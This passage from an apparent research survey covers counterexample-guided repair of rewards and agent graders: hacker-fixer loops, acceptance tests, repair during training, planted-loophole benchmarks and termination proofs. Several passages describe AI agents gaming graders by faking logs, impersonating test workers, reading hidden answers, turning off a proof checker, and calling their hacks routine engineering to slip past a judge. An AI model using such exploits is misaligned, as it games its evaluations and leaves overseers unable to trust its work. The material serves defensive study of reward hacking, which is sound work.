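5. If the patch passes, the hacker attacks the new version.

The loop runs for at most 15 rounds and usually stops earlier if all three attempts fail. On Terminal Bench, it cost about $1.45 per task, excluding some calls to the judge and reviewer.

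One task asks the agent to repair a program that manages worker processes and shuts them down properly. The hacker first faked the log entries that the grader checked, so the fixer made the grader monitor the processes directly. The hacker then tampered with the test workers, and after the next patch it impersonated them. After a third patch, it generated replacement workers that imitated the expected behaviour. The fixer finally protected the original workers from modification, and the hacker's next three attempts earned no reward.

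### Comparison with CEGIS

The loop has counterparts to most parts of CEGIS:

| CEGIS | Hacker-fixer loop |
|---|---|
| Candidate program | The grader, working environment and file list |
| Solver that looks for a failing input | The hacker, with a judge to confirm its exploits |
| Counterexample | A run that earns full reward without doing the task |
| Specification | The task's instructions, as the judge interprets them |
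| Solver that fills the holes | The fixer |
| Growing list of failing inputs | No direct counterpart; the loop keeps a growing list of legitimate solutions |

The hacker is a falsifier, so it can miss exploits, and the judge can misclassify runs. The judge receives a summary of the attack and, when available, the last 3,000 characters of the grader's output.

Unlike the sketch compiler, the loop doesn't test new candidates on earlier counterexamples. Its acceptance tests don't even replay the exploit that prompted the patch, so the loop relies on the next attack to reveal a failed patch. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes this check in a test that every task must pass before release, which requires two honest solutions to score 1 and a set of scripted cheats to score 0.

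CEGIS has no counterpart to the acceptance tests because its sketch compiler compares each candidate with a full specification, so any wrong output counts as a failure. The hacker looks only for undeserved reward. Without acceptance tests, the loop could therefore accept a grader that blocks every attack by rejecting every submission.

### Testing a patch before accepting it

Each of the three tests looks for a different kind of damage:

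- The patch review rejects changes that weaken meaningful checks, hide the tests or alter what counts as completing the task.
- The replay runs every stored legitimate solution against the patched grader, and all of them must pass.
- In the fresh solve, a solver attempts the original task without seeing the grader or a known solution. If it passes, its solution usually joins the stored ones.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of these tests by removing them one at a time and then all together. Claude Opus 5 had three honest attempts and three attacks on each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and it could read the grader's code during the attacks.

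| Version of the loop | Honest success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original graders | 93.1% | 99.3% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solve | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None of the three tests | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Without any acceptance tests, honest success fell by 20 percentage points and attack success by less than 6. Part of the drop in attack success may come from graders that reject more submissions of every kind. Removing one test at a time reduced honest success much less, which suggests that the tests are partly redundant. Without the fresh solve, attack success was ten points higher, which is harder to explain because that test protects honest solutions. The difference may be chance variation between runs of the loop.

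The first round on one task, writing a command-line image classifier, shows why replay alone isn't enough. The fixer added checks to stop agents from looking up answers by filename, and shortened the list of files that the grader receives. All 11 stored solutions still passed. But a fresh solver's legitimate program failed because it depended on an additional file that was no longer on the list. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer put the file back on the list while keeping the new checks. The 11 stored solutions and another fresh solve then passed.

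Zhong and colleagues had a more serious problem when they applied an earlier version of the loop to KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. They tested each patch only against a reference solution. The fixer blocked the standard way of loading custom code, and this passed the tests because the reference solution didn't use it. The final grader stopped every attack in their test set, but the honest success rate fell from 98% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 90% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Relaxing two of the defences restored the rates to 98% and 92%, and the attacks still failed.

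A fresh solve doesn't fully prevent this narrowing. When Zhong and colleagues used one for each patch on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that also rejected legitimate changes to the model's objective. With all three tests, Zeng and colleagues saw the same model's rate fall only from 80.7% to 79.1%, but they used a different set of tasks and a different fixer.

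Some graders cannot be repaired without changing the environment. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish the two. The developers would have to make the overwriting observable to the grader.

### What makes the search and repair effective

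Zeng and colleagues also removed three other parts of the loop. The first column of results in the table is for attacks by Claude Opus 5 when it could see the grader's code. The second is for attacks when Opus could not see the code but had descriptions of eight published exploits.

| Version of the loop | Attack success with the code | Attack success with published exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only, no repairs | 96.1% | 18.3% |
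| Full loop | 63.1% | 5.2% |
| Hacker cannot read the grader | 91.2% | 15.7% |
| Fixer cannot change the file list | 86.6% | 14.1% |
| No separation | 92.8% | 82.0% |

Honest success stayed between 91% and 95% in all these versions. When the hacker could not read the grader, the repairs added little protection beyond what separation already provided. That version also cost only $0.54 per task, probably because the hacker ran out of exploits sooner. In one KernelBench task, hackers with access to the grader's code twice found a way to inflate the measured speed by slowing down the program used for comparison. Hackers without access to the code did not find it in 49 attempts.

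The file list can let the agent influence grading again. If the list includes a tool that the grader runs, the agent's altered copy replaces the original. The automatically drafted list is deliberately broad, so the fixer needs to be able to shorten it.

Separating the agent from the grader has a large effect on the published exploits because they tamper with software that the grader uses, and most of those changes don't reach a fresh container. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but new attacks often succeeded on benchmarks where the agent and grader shared an environment.

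Separating the grader from the agent can't fix a weak test, and it gives less protection when the grader has to run the agent's code. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two hacks that succeeded against an isolated grader. In one, the agent submitted a mathematical proof with a setting that turned off part of the proof checker. In the other, it downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. The grader could not have detected the second hack from the submission alone, because an honest agent could have produced the same file.

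In such cases, the judge needs evidence about how the agent reached its answer. When Zheng and colleagues compared two methods for detecting whether an agent had used a loophole, the one that read only the transcript was right 36% of the time, and the one that used records from the surrounding infrastructure was right 96% of the time.

### Repair during training

An agent in training may discover loopholes that an earlier search missed. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, therefore repair graders while the agent trains. Automatic detectors check each passing run for signs such as altered tests or access to protected data. If they flag a run, the agent keeps its reward, and a separate model starts work on a patch. The patch takes effect only if it meets three conditions:

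- It leaves the task's specification and scored tests intact.
- The flagged exploit fails on replay.
- Known valid solutions still pass.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 256 coding tasks with eight known kinds of loophole. They measured hacking with a separate correctness check that neither the agent nor the repair model saw. The agent was a small model first trained on a mixture of honest and hacking examples. The first two columns of results cover training, and the last gives the share of 120 new tasks that the agent solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

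| Method | Tasks repaired | Runs that hacked | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Repair before training, task by task | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, with patches shared among similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, task by task | 81 | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, with shared patches | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

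Either sharing patches or repairing during training was enough to keep hacking below 1% and roughly double the share of new tasks solved. Repairing during training also closed two kinds of loophole that the earlier search had missed. When patches were shared, the share of new tasks solved was five points higher with repair during training than with repair before it, but this difference is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

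The advantage of repair during training is clearer for a separate group of 32 tasks, which had secure graders but only two or three test cases each. Isolating the graders more strictly fixed none of these tasks. During training, the agent learned formulas that passed the test cases but failed on other inputs. Lu and colleagues exposed these formulas by running several passing programs on new inputs, then added tests for the inputs where the programs disagreed. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

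They leave the reward unchanged because penalties can have side effects. When they penalised runs that a judging model flagged from the agent's reasoning and code, the agent learned to describe its hacks as routine engineering, and the judge then missed more than 99% of them. Penalties based on the automatic detectors kept the hacking rate at 0.14%, but they also penalised slow but valid solutions, and the agent solved only 38.3% of the new tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines both approaches in training by removing the reward from confirmed hacks and using those hacks to find weaknesses in the environments.

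With repair, a false alarm should do no harm, because a patch made in response would have to block one valid solution while admitting the others, and the tests normally treat all valid solutions alike. The detectors raised 448 false alarms, and none led to an accepted patch. But the patch for the image-classifier task admitted 11 valid solutions and blocked another, so the tests can treat valid solutions differently.

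Repair worked less well when it began after the agent had learned to hack. Lu and colleagues repaired the training tasks of such an agent, and hacking on those tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two training steps. After 80 steps, however, the agent still hacked in 85.7% of runs on new tasks with unrepaired graders.

### Environments with planted loopholes

In an ordinary environment, researchers rarely know every loophole, so they can't tell how many hacks their detectors miss. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids part of this problem by planting loopholes that software can detect. Each loophole has a function $h(o, a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$, taken after observation $o$, uses it, and 0 otherwise. The hack rate is the share of trajectories in which at least one of these functions returns 1, so no person or model has to interpret the trajectories to measure it.

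The researchers first added four kinds of loophole to text-based games: a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, files that let a player read an opponent's instructions, and files that let a player alter them. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 34.8% for the bugs and 12.7% for the hidden solutions.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the idea to 89 terminal tasks. They placed the solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open and recorded every access to these files. The table shows how often five models used them under different instructions.

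| Model | No warning | General warning about loopholes | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because designers can't forbid a loophole they don't know about. It roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate rose. The explicit ban also had gaps. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the files as long as it didn't read them.

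If reward hacking means using any loophole, these rates are a lower bound, because the software records only the planted loopholes. A recorded access certainly happened, but how to interpret it may be unclear. For example, in one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

Hack rates also depend heavily on the kind of loophole. Roth and colleagues tested four of these models on two other benchmarks. The models hacked in at most 2% of cases on the programming problems from Gabor and colleagues, but in 78–100% of cases on a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack can pass. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often with the planted files but least often with the contradictory tests.

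Researchers could also plant loopholes to measure how thoroughly a repair loop searches. If a hacker finds only eight of ten planted loopholes, it probably misses some of the original ones too. Finding all ten would be weaker evidence of a thorough search, because an unknown flaw in a grader may be much harder to find than a planted folder of answers.

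## When the loop is guaranteed to stop

The hacker-fixer loop for graders stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if all three attacks in a round fail. This limits the work spent on repair but does not guarantee that the final grader has no loopholes. A mathematical guarantee could be that the loop makes only finitely many repairs, that its final reward is sound, or that the agent's average loss under the true objective shrinks towards zero.

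A loop can meet one of these guarantees without meeting the others. It may stop at an unsound reward if the falsifier is weak. It may also approach a sound reward forever without reaching it, or reduce the average loss to zero while new failures continue to appear.

Jha and Seshia count a loop as successful if it eventually settles on a correct program and never changes it again, even if it cannot detect that it has finished. A designer using such a loop would not know when to stop testing.

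### Finitely many candidates

Suppose the delivery robot's checkpoint bonus must be a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1. There are 11 candidates, and each counterexample rules out at least the current one. If every repair is consistent with all earlier counterexamples, the loop never tries a candidate twice, so it ends after at most 11 counterexamples. By then it has either found a sound bonus or shown that none of the 11 is sound. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) gives the same argument for logical formulas with finitely many variables.

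The loop must also stop if the set of configurations is finite, even if the weights can take any value, as long as each repair makes the reward sound in every configuration on the list. Under that condition, no configuration can appear twice.

These limits are often too high to be useful. Six weights with 100 possible values each give a trillion candidates. The actual number of rounds depends on how many candidates a typical counterexample rules out, and Jha and Seshia relate this to the teaching dimension, a measure from learning theory. Imagine a helpful teacher who knows the right answer and picks examples to identify it. The teaching dimension of a class $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of examples that the teacher needs for the hardest target in the class:

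$$TD(\mathcal{C}) = \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here $T(c)$ contains every list of examples that fits $c$ and no other candidate. For the sketch `y = x * ??`, one example is enough, because the correct output for $x = 1$ determines the constant. For a table of the sums of two 4-bit numbers, the teacher has to show all 256 entries, because a table that differs only in a missing entry would also fit the examples.

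Jha and Seshia proved that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples the loop needs for its hardest target. The loop may need many more, since the checker returns whichever counterexample it finds first. The teaching dimension can be as high as the number of candidates minus one. Suppose a behaviour is acceptable either in all 100 configurations or in all but one. To establish that it is acceptable everywhere, the teacher has to show all 100.

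The lower bound assumes that only one candidate is correct. Many rewards can be sound for the same task, so a reward-repair loop may finish sooner. The sketch with one shared bonus may still need only one counterexample, while the sketch with a separate number for each configuration may need one for each configuration.

Jha and Seshia proved that solving the problem with the fewest queries is NP-hard. Each example rules out some of the wrong candidates, and ruling out all of them with as few examples as possible is the set cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

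### Infinitely many candidates

When there are infinitely many candidates, a loop that rules out one at a time may never stop. Jha and Seshia studied how the classes of programs a loop can learn depend on the counterexamples it receives and whether it can store all of them. In their model, examples are whole numbers, a program is a set of these numbers, and a counterexample is a number that the candidate wrongly includes.

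*Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) compares a checker that returns any counterexample with one that always returns the smallest. It illustrates the difference with a program that must recognise the points inside a rectangle on a grid, with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). If the first candidate accepts every point, the counterexamples nearest the centre are (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). These four identify the rectangle, whereas an arbitrary counterexample might be a million steps away and reveal much less.

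Both checkers allow the loop to learn the same classes. If the checker returns 15, the learner can test a candidate that contains only 0, then one that contains only 1, and so on up to 15. The first that fails gives the smallest counterexample. This takes extra queries, but the result concerns only what the loop can eventually learn, not how quickly.

Limiting the size of counterexamples reduces what the loop can learn. If a checker never returns a number above a fixed limit, the learner cannot distinguish programs that differ only above that limit. A search of delivery layouts with at most 30 passes has the same weakness, which no improvement in the repair step can make up for.

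Another checker returns only counterexamples smaller than the largest correct example seen so far. Jha and Seshia modelled it on the industrial practice of simulating a system for about as long as its known correct runs. If every failure is longer than every correct run, this checker finds none of them. For example, a simulation that lasts only as long as a normal delivery may end before the robot can circle 15 times.

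With unlimited memory, a loop that uses this checker can learn strictly less than one that receives arbitrary counterexamples. With limited memory, each can learn some classes that the other cannot. The checker helps a learner with limited memory because its answers depend on past examples, so the learner can query it to recover examples it has forgotten.

### Infinitely many constraints

Reward weights are usually real numbers, and so are many configuration parameters. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat repair in this setting as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints:

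$$\min_\theta \; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in X$$

In repairs of neural networks and simpler models, $\theta$ contains the model's parameters, $x$ is an input, and $J$ measures the harm done by the repair, such as lost accuracy. For a reward function, $\theta$ would be the weights and $x$ the configuration. The function $g$ would be the gap between the best return that meets the requirement $\varphi$ and the best return that violates it.

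The loop replaces the infinite set $X$ with a growing list. In each round it finds the best $\theta$ for the constraints on the list, then looks for the $x$ with the lowest $g$. If that value is below zero, the loop adds $x$ to the list. Otherwise, it stops.

Boetius and colleagues first proved that whenever the loop stops, its answer is optimal. The list contains only some of the constraints, so the best answer for the list is at least as good as the best answer to the full problem. If the answer for the list also satisfies all the other constraints, it must be optimal for the full problem.

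The loop has been proved to always stop in two cases. In one, $g$ is linear in $x$, and $X$ is a bounded region with flat sides. A linear function on such a region is lowest at a corner, so every counterexample is a corner, and the region has finitely many corners. Once the loop finds a corner, every later repair satisfies that corner's constraint, so the loop cannot return it again. A box with ten parameters has 1,024 corners, so the loop makes at most 1,024 repairs.

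The other case requires $X$ to be a box and $g$ to be continuous and monotone in each parameter when the others are fixed. From any worst point, moving each parameter in turn to the edge of the box, in the direction that does not raise $g$, leads to a corner that is at least as bad. The result covers single neurons of two common types and simple linear classifiers.

When the corners are known in advance, the designer doesn't need a loop. For simple regression models with one input, Boetius and colleagues imposed the constraints at both ends of each input range and solved a single optimisation problem. With the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification. Two loop-based methods, limited to two and five repairs, reached 58% and 30% respectively.

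Reward gaps often have a more complicated shape. For example, circling might be worthwhile only in medium-sized buildings, because small ones have no loop and large ones leave too little time to complete it. The worst configuration is inside the range of sizes, and it may change with the weights. Boetius and colleagues faced the same difficulty with full neural networks, and could neither prove nor disprove that the repair loop stops when the inputs are bounded.

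### How the loop can run forever

With unbounded inputs, the loop can move away from the answer forever. In one example by Boetius and colleagues, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \max(0, -\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max(0, \theta - x) + \max(0, -\theta) \ge 1 \;\text{ for all real } x$$

The correct answer is $\theta = -1$, which satisfies the constraint for every $x$. But the loop starts with a value that has zero cost, say $\theta = 0$. The checker returns $x = 0$, where the left-hand side is 0. The minimum-cost repair is $\theta = 1$, which also has zero cost. The checker then returns $x = 1$, the next repair is $\theta = 2$, and so on. Each repair fixes every known counterexample but moves $\theta$ further from $-1$.

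The loop can also run forever with bounded inputs, even if the checker is complete. Boetius and colleagues' simplest example has one parameter:

$$\min_\theta \; |\theta| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \ge x \;\text{ for all } x \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The answer is $\theta = 1$. Without any constraints, the loop starts at $\theta = 0$. If the checker returns the worst violation, $x = 1$, the first repair gives $\theta = 1$ and the loop stops. But a checker that returns any violation might give

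$$x_N = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

in round $N$. The first four counterexamples are 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3. Each repair raises $\theta$ just enough to satisfy the latest one, so $\theta$ takes the same values. After 98 rounds it is 0.49. It never passes 1/2, and the loop never finds out that it needs to reach 1. All the counterexamples are real, and each of them rules out infinitely many values of $\theta$.

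Most available checkers stop at the first violation they find, so Boetius and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They repaired image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and other models, using both these checkers and ones that search for the worst violation. On the larger networks, searching for the worst violation usually led to fewer repairs but took longer overall because each search was slower. They saved further time by starting with a fast falsifier and switching to a complete checker only when the falsifier found nothing more. They found no practical disadvantage to using arbitrary counterexamples.

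The case for using the worst counterexample may be stronger in reward repair. Each repaired reward usually requires a new round of training, so a longer search for that counterexample can be worthwhile if it avoids a few repairs.

### Requiring a margin

A loop on continuous parameters can be made to stop by requiring each repair to satisfy its constraints by a margin. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2015) uses this idea in a loop that searches for a function proving a controller correct. Each counterexample then rules out a ball of candidates around the current one, and only finitely many such balls fit in a bounded space.

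In the one-parameter example, suppose each repair must exceed every known counterexample by at least 0.1. If the first counterexample is 1/6, the repair gives $\theta \approx 0.267$, so the next counterexample must be larger than that. Successive counterexamples are more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten fit between 0 and 1. The final value may be as high as 1.1, which is slightly more than necessary.

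*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) similarly proves that its loop either finds a solution or runs out of candidates after finitely many rounds. Running out does not prove that the original problem is unsolvable, because a solution might exist that lacks the required margin.

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) adapts an earlier result to give a limit on the number of rounds:

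$$\left(\frac{2RL}{t} + 1\right)^d$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $R$ is the radius of the region containing the candidates, $t$ is the largest violation the designer will tolerate, and $L$ limits how fast the constraint can change with the parameters. A candidate that violates a constraint by more than $t$ must be at least $t/L$ away from any candidate that satisfies it, which keeps successive candidates apart. With $R = L = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the limit is 21 rounds for one parameter but about 86 million for six, the number of weights in He and Dragan's driving task.

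The same reasoning applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, as long as the weights and the features' totals are bounded. A small change in the weights then changes every policy's return only slightly, so the gap between the best acceptable return and the best unacceptable return also changes little. The loop therefore stops if the search finds every violation larger than the tolerance and each repair satisfies all the constraints on the list. A margin also protects against imperfect training, which could undo a repair like the one that left delivery only 0.2 ahead of circling.

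Later work has not settled whether the loop always stops for neural networks. Boetius and Leue note that their loop for repairing policies may not stop, but that if it does and uses a complete checker, the resulting policy is safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) write that repair by fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination or progress.

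Their own method avoids fine-tuning. It repairs controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. The method calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach. If this set touches an unsafe region, the method searches for a different action in the cell where the problem appears. If no action there is safe, it goes back one step and tries again, since a car, for example, may already be going too fast to brake in time. Each successful search adds a constraint that later repairs must satisfy.

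Kresse and colleagues proved that this procedure always stops and that any controller it certifies is safe. The procedure can also stop with the answer "unknown". The set of states it calculates may include some that the real system never reaches, so it may be unable to certify a safe repair.

### The end of the delivery example

With a checkpoint bonus of $w$, the delivery robot's direct route beats a loop of $k$ passes by

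$$g(w, k) = 10 - (k - 1)w$$

This is linear in $k$, so the worst layout is always the one with the longest loop. Suppose $k$ is at most 50. At the original bonus of 1, the worst counterexample is $k = 50$, where the loop earns 50 and the direct route earns 11. To rule it out, the designers need $w$ below 10/49, or about 0.204, so they choose 0.2. This one repair makes the reward sound in every layout.

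The earlier searches returned $k = 15$ and then $k = 20$, which lowered the bonus to 0.7 and then 0.5. If the next two searches return 30 and 40, the bonus falls to 0.3 and then 0.2, and the repair loop ends after four repairs. The process takes the most repairs when each search returns the shortest loop that still causes a failure. The table shows how many repairs the designers need if they always choose the largest bonus that fixes the known counterexamples.

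| Counterexample returned | Bonus in steps of 0.1 | Bonus in steps of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest loop | 1 repair, to 0.2 | 1 repair, to 0.204 |
| Shortest loop that causes a failure | 8 repairs, to 0.2 | 40 repairs, to 0.204 |

With steps of 0.001, the slow search goes through every layout from $k = 11$ to $k = 50$. It stops because $k$ is a whole number with an upper limit. Coarse steps reduce the number of repairs because each step lowers the bonus further than the counterexample requires, which has the same effect as a margin.

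If $k$ has no upper limit, every positive bonus fails because the loop eventually earns more than the direct route, so only $w = 0$ is sound. There is also no worst counterexample, since a longer loop is always worse. If the bonus can be any real number, a search that returns longer and longer loops pushes it towards zero, but each repair leaves it positive, so repair never ends. If the bonus is limited to steps of 0.1, a layout with 102 passes rules out 0.1 and leaves only zero.

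A zero bonus removes the encouragement the designers wanted. A different form of reward, such as the two-state reward machine that gives a reward only for the first pass, avoids this problem.

### Guarantees for reward-repair methods

Counterexample-Guided Apprenticeship Learning (CEGAL) always stops, but for a different reason than the sketch compiler does. A setting between 0 and 1 balances imitating the expert against avoiding known failures. In Zhou and Li's experiments, each unsafe policy halves the distance between this setting and its lower bound, and the algorithm stops if a policy is still unsafe when the distance is at most 0.00001, which allows about 18 unsafe policies in a row. Each new safe policy raises the lower bound by at least 0.000005, so the bound can rise at most 200,000 times before reaching 1. From then on, the method is ordinary apprenticeship learning, which has its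 own convergence proof.

With these settings, the loop could run for about 3.2 million iterations before that point, according to the formula in the proof, whereas the experiments stopped at 50. CEGAL is guaranteed to stop because of the schedule for the setting. It would stop even if it learned nothing from the counterexamples, and new counterexamples may still exist when it does.

Zhou and Li's main theorem guarantees that if CEGAL starts with a safe policy, it returns a policy that meets the safety formula and whose expected features are at least as close to the expert's as those of the starting policy. CEGAL may return the starting policy itself, which in the cart-pole task lets the pole fall. That outcome could mean that no safe policy comes close to the expert or that the search missed one, and the theorem does not show which.

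Xu and colleagues' method for inferring reward machines is closer to the finite case. With a fixed set of events and possible rewards, there are only finitely many machines of each size. The loop never reuses a machine that contradicts a recorded run, and the smallest machine that fits the runs never has more states than the true one. The loop can therefore change its machine only finitely many times. But the agent has to find each counterexample by exploring, which may take any amount of time, so it has no way to determine that the current machine is final.

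Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which Jha and Seshia use as an example of their scheme, stops when an oracle confirms that its automaton is correct. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning a target with ten states takes at most nine counterexamples. If the automaton were a reward machine, the oracle would have to know the intended objective well enough to compare it with the whole machine.

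### Regret and the number of loopholes

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) comes with a guarantee about average loss. The regret of a round is the difference between the best possible true return and the true return of the policies that the method runs in that round. For one version of PBRR, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the total regret over $T$ rounds is at most

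$$\text{Regret}(T) \le C\sqrt{T}$$

with high probability. The average regret per round is then at most $C/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks to zero. If $C = 10$, the total is at most 100 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, while the average falls from 1 to 0.1.

The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of the run, with known limits on the weights and features. It also assumes that people's answers follow the probability formula PBRR uses. The method must keep track of every policy that could still be optimal, and sometimes compare the two of them whose outcomes are most uncertain instead of the trained policy and the reference policy. If the environment's dynamics are unknown, the bound also grows with the number of states and actions.

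The constant can be very large. In the version for unknown dynamics, it includes a factor that depends on how much the returns of two runs can differ. If they can differ by 10 points, this factor is about 22,000. When one run is that much better, almost every answer favours it, so it is hard to tell from the answers how large the difference is.

A bound of this form allows the number of loopholes to grow without limit. Suppose the agent uses a new loophole in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and loses 1 point each time. After 10,000 rounds it has used 100 loopholes, for a total regret of 100 and an average of 0.01 per round. The average keeps shrinking even as the agent uses more loopholes. If every failure adds at least $\Delta$ to the regret, there can be at most $C\sqrt{T}/\Delta$ failures in $T$ rounds. This number still grows with $T$, so only a fixed limit on the total regret would cap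 it.

Rare loopholes may hardly affect the regret. A failure that loses 10 points in one layout out of a million adds only 0.00001 to the expected regret per round. Regret also covers only the policies the method ran, whereas a loophole makes a reward unsound even if no policy has used it yet.

In their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turned off the extra exploration because tracking all possibly optimal policies is intractable for the nonlinear rewards they used. They proved separately that, in this simpler version, as the number of rounds goes to infinity, the optimal policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy on the true objective. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, with the reference policy as the base policy. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

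The theorem also requires people to answer without errors, always preferring the run whose decisions were closer in value to the best available ones. The comparisons must cover every run that the two policies can produce. In the experiments, the simulated answers were noisy and depended on the total return, so neither theorem covers them. The good results there are separate evidence for the method.

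### Where the assumptions fail

Most guarantees that the final reward is sound assume a complete checker. With a falsifier, a loop over finitely many candidates still stops, and may stop sooner because the falsifier finds fewer counterexamples, but the final reward may be unsound. For the delivery robot, a search that covers only layouts with up to 30 passes accepts a bonus of 0.3, because circling earns at most 9 in those layouts and the direct route earns 10.3. In a layout with $k = 35$ passes, circling earns 10.5, so the robot circles.

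The proofs also assume that the search and the repair solve their optimisation problems exactly. In the search, a poorly trained policy can produce a false counterexample. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* describes the same problem with approximate solvers, where a false counterexample can keep the loop running after it has found a solution, or fail to rule out any candidate. In the repair, a neural network fitted to a list of counterexamples may not satisfy all of them. An earlier failure can then return, so the argument that each candidate appears only once no longer holds.

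The set of configurations has to stay fixed as well. If a larger battery allows the delivery robot to make 60 passes, looping earns 12 at a bonus of 0.2, while the direct route earns 10.2. The designers then have to start the search again and lower the bonus to 0.1. A new tool or a newly accessible file can have the same effect on a grader of language-model agents. If such changes never end, the repairs never end either, although each repair loop may stop.

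Finally, the allowed rewards may not include a sound one. With finitely many candidates and a complete checker, the loop eventually rules them all out, so the designers learn that none is sound. With real-valued weights and no margin, the loop may keep proposing new weights forever, and the designers cannot tell from the failures whether it will eventually find a sound reward. For instance, no weights work in the earlier task that required a left turn in one configuration and a right turn in another. The designers would have to give the reward function more information or change its form.

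## How often repaired rewards fail again

When a repair loop stops, its designers still don't know how many loopholes remain. To find out, they can attack the repaired reward with a search whose results the repair never used. Any failure it finds is a new counterexample. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that earn the reward without doing the task. The rate means little without a description of the attack, because a stronger model, access to the grader's code or a few more tries can each raise it.

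Replaying old counterexamples is a much weaker test than running a new search. After the first repair in the delivery example, a replay of the layout with 15 passes would have found no fault, but a new search found one in a layout with 20. The distinction also matters in software security, where *P2Patch* (2026) describes a loop that patches a flaw, attacks the patched program and adds each confirmed bypass to the list that the next patch must block. The attacker can run out of budget before finding a remaining bypass, so the final patch is also checked with separate tests that were not used to build it.

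### Fresh attacks on repaired graders

The most detailed figures come from Zeng and colleagues, who ran their hacker-fixer loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and saved the graders at several points. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5, then attacked each saved version without any information from the loop. It made three attempts per task under each of three conditions:

- With no extra information, it received only the task, the working environment and the instruction to cheat.
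- With published exploits, it also received descriptions of eight known attacks.
- With the code visible, it received the current grader and the list of files that the grader accepts, but no descriptions of attacks.

An attempt counted as a success if it earned full reward and a judging model confirmed that it was a hack. The first three results columns show the share of attempts that succeeded, and the last shows the share of tasks with at least one success in three attempts.

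| Version of the grader | Code visible | No extra information | Published exploits | Tasks broken, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Separated from the agent | 96.1% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 99.0% |
| After 2 rounds | 76.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 84.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 72.9% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 79.4% |
| After 10 rounds | 67.0% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 74.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 63.1% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 71.6% |

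With the code visible, the first two rounds lowered the success rate by almost 10 points each, the next three by 1.3 points each, and the last ten by about 1 point each. With no extra information, the first two rounds lowered it by 5.9 points each and the last ten by only 0.1 points each.

The loop probably closes the easiest loopholes first, which would explain part of the slowdown. It also drops a task once three attacks in a round have failed, so fewer graders change in later rounds. The averages therefore don't show how much another round helps a task that is still in the loop. Chance also affects the percentages, each of which is based on 306 attempts. With the code visible, the drop between rounds 10 and 15 amounts to 12 fewer successes.

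After 15 rounds, Opus exploited the grader in 193 of its 306 attempts (63.1%) with the code visible. It succeeded in 88% of its attempts on 73 tasks and in none on the other 29. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three attempts per task would break about 95% of the tasks instead of 72%. The loop seems to have secured some graders fairly well and left others almost as easy to exploit as before.

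Zeng and colleagues chose 102 tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the rates measure how well the repairs worked on vulnerable graders, not how common loopholes are in the benchmark.

### Other attackers and benchmarks

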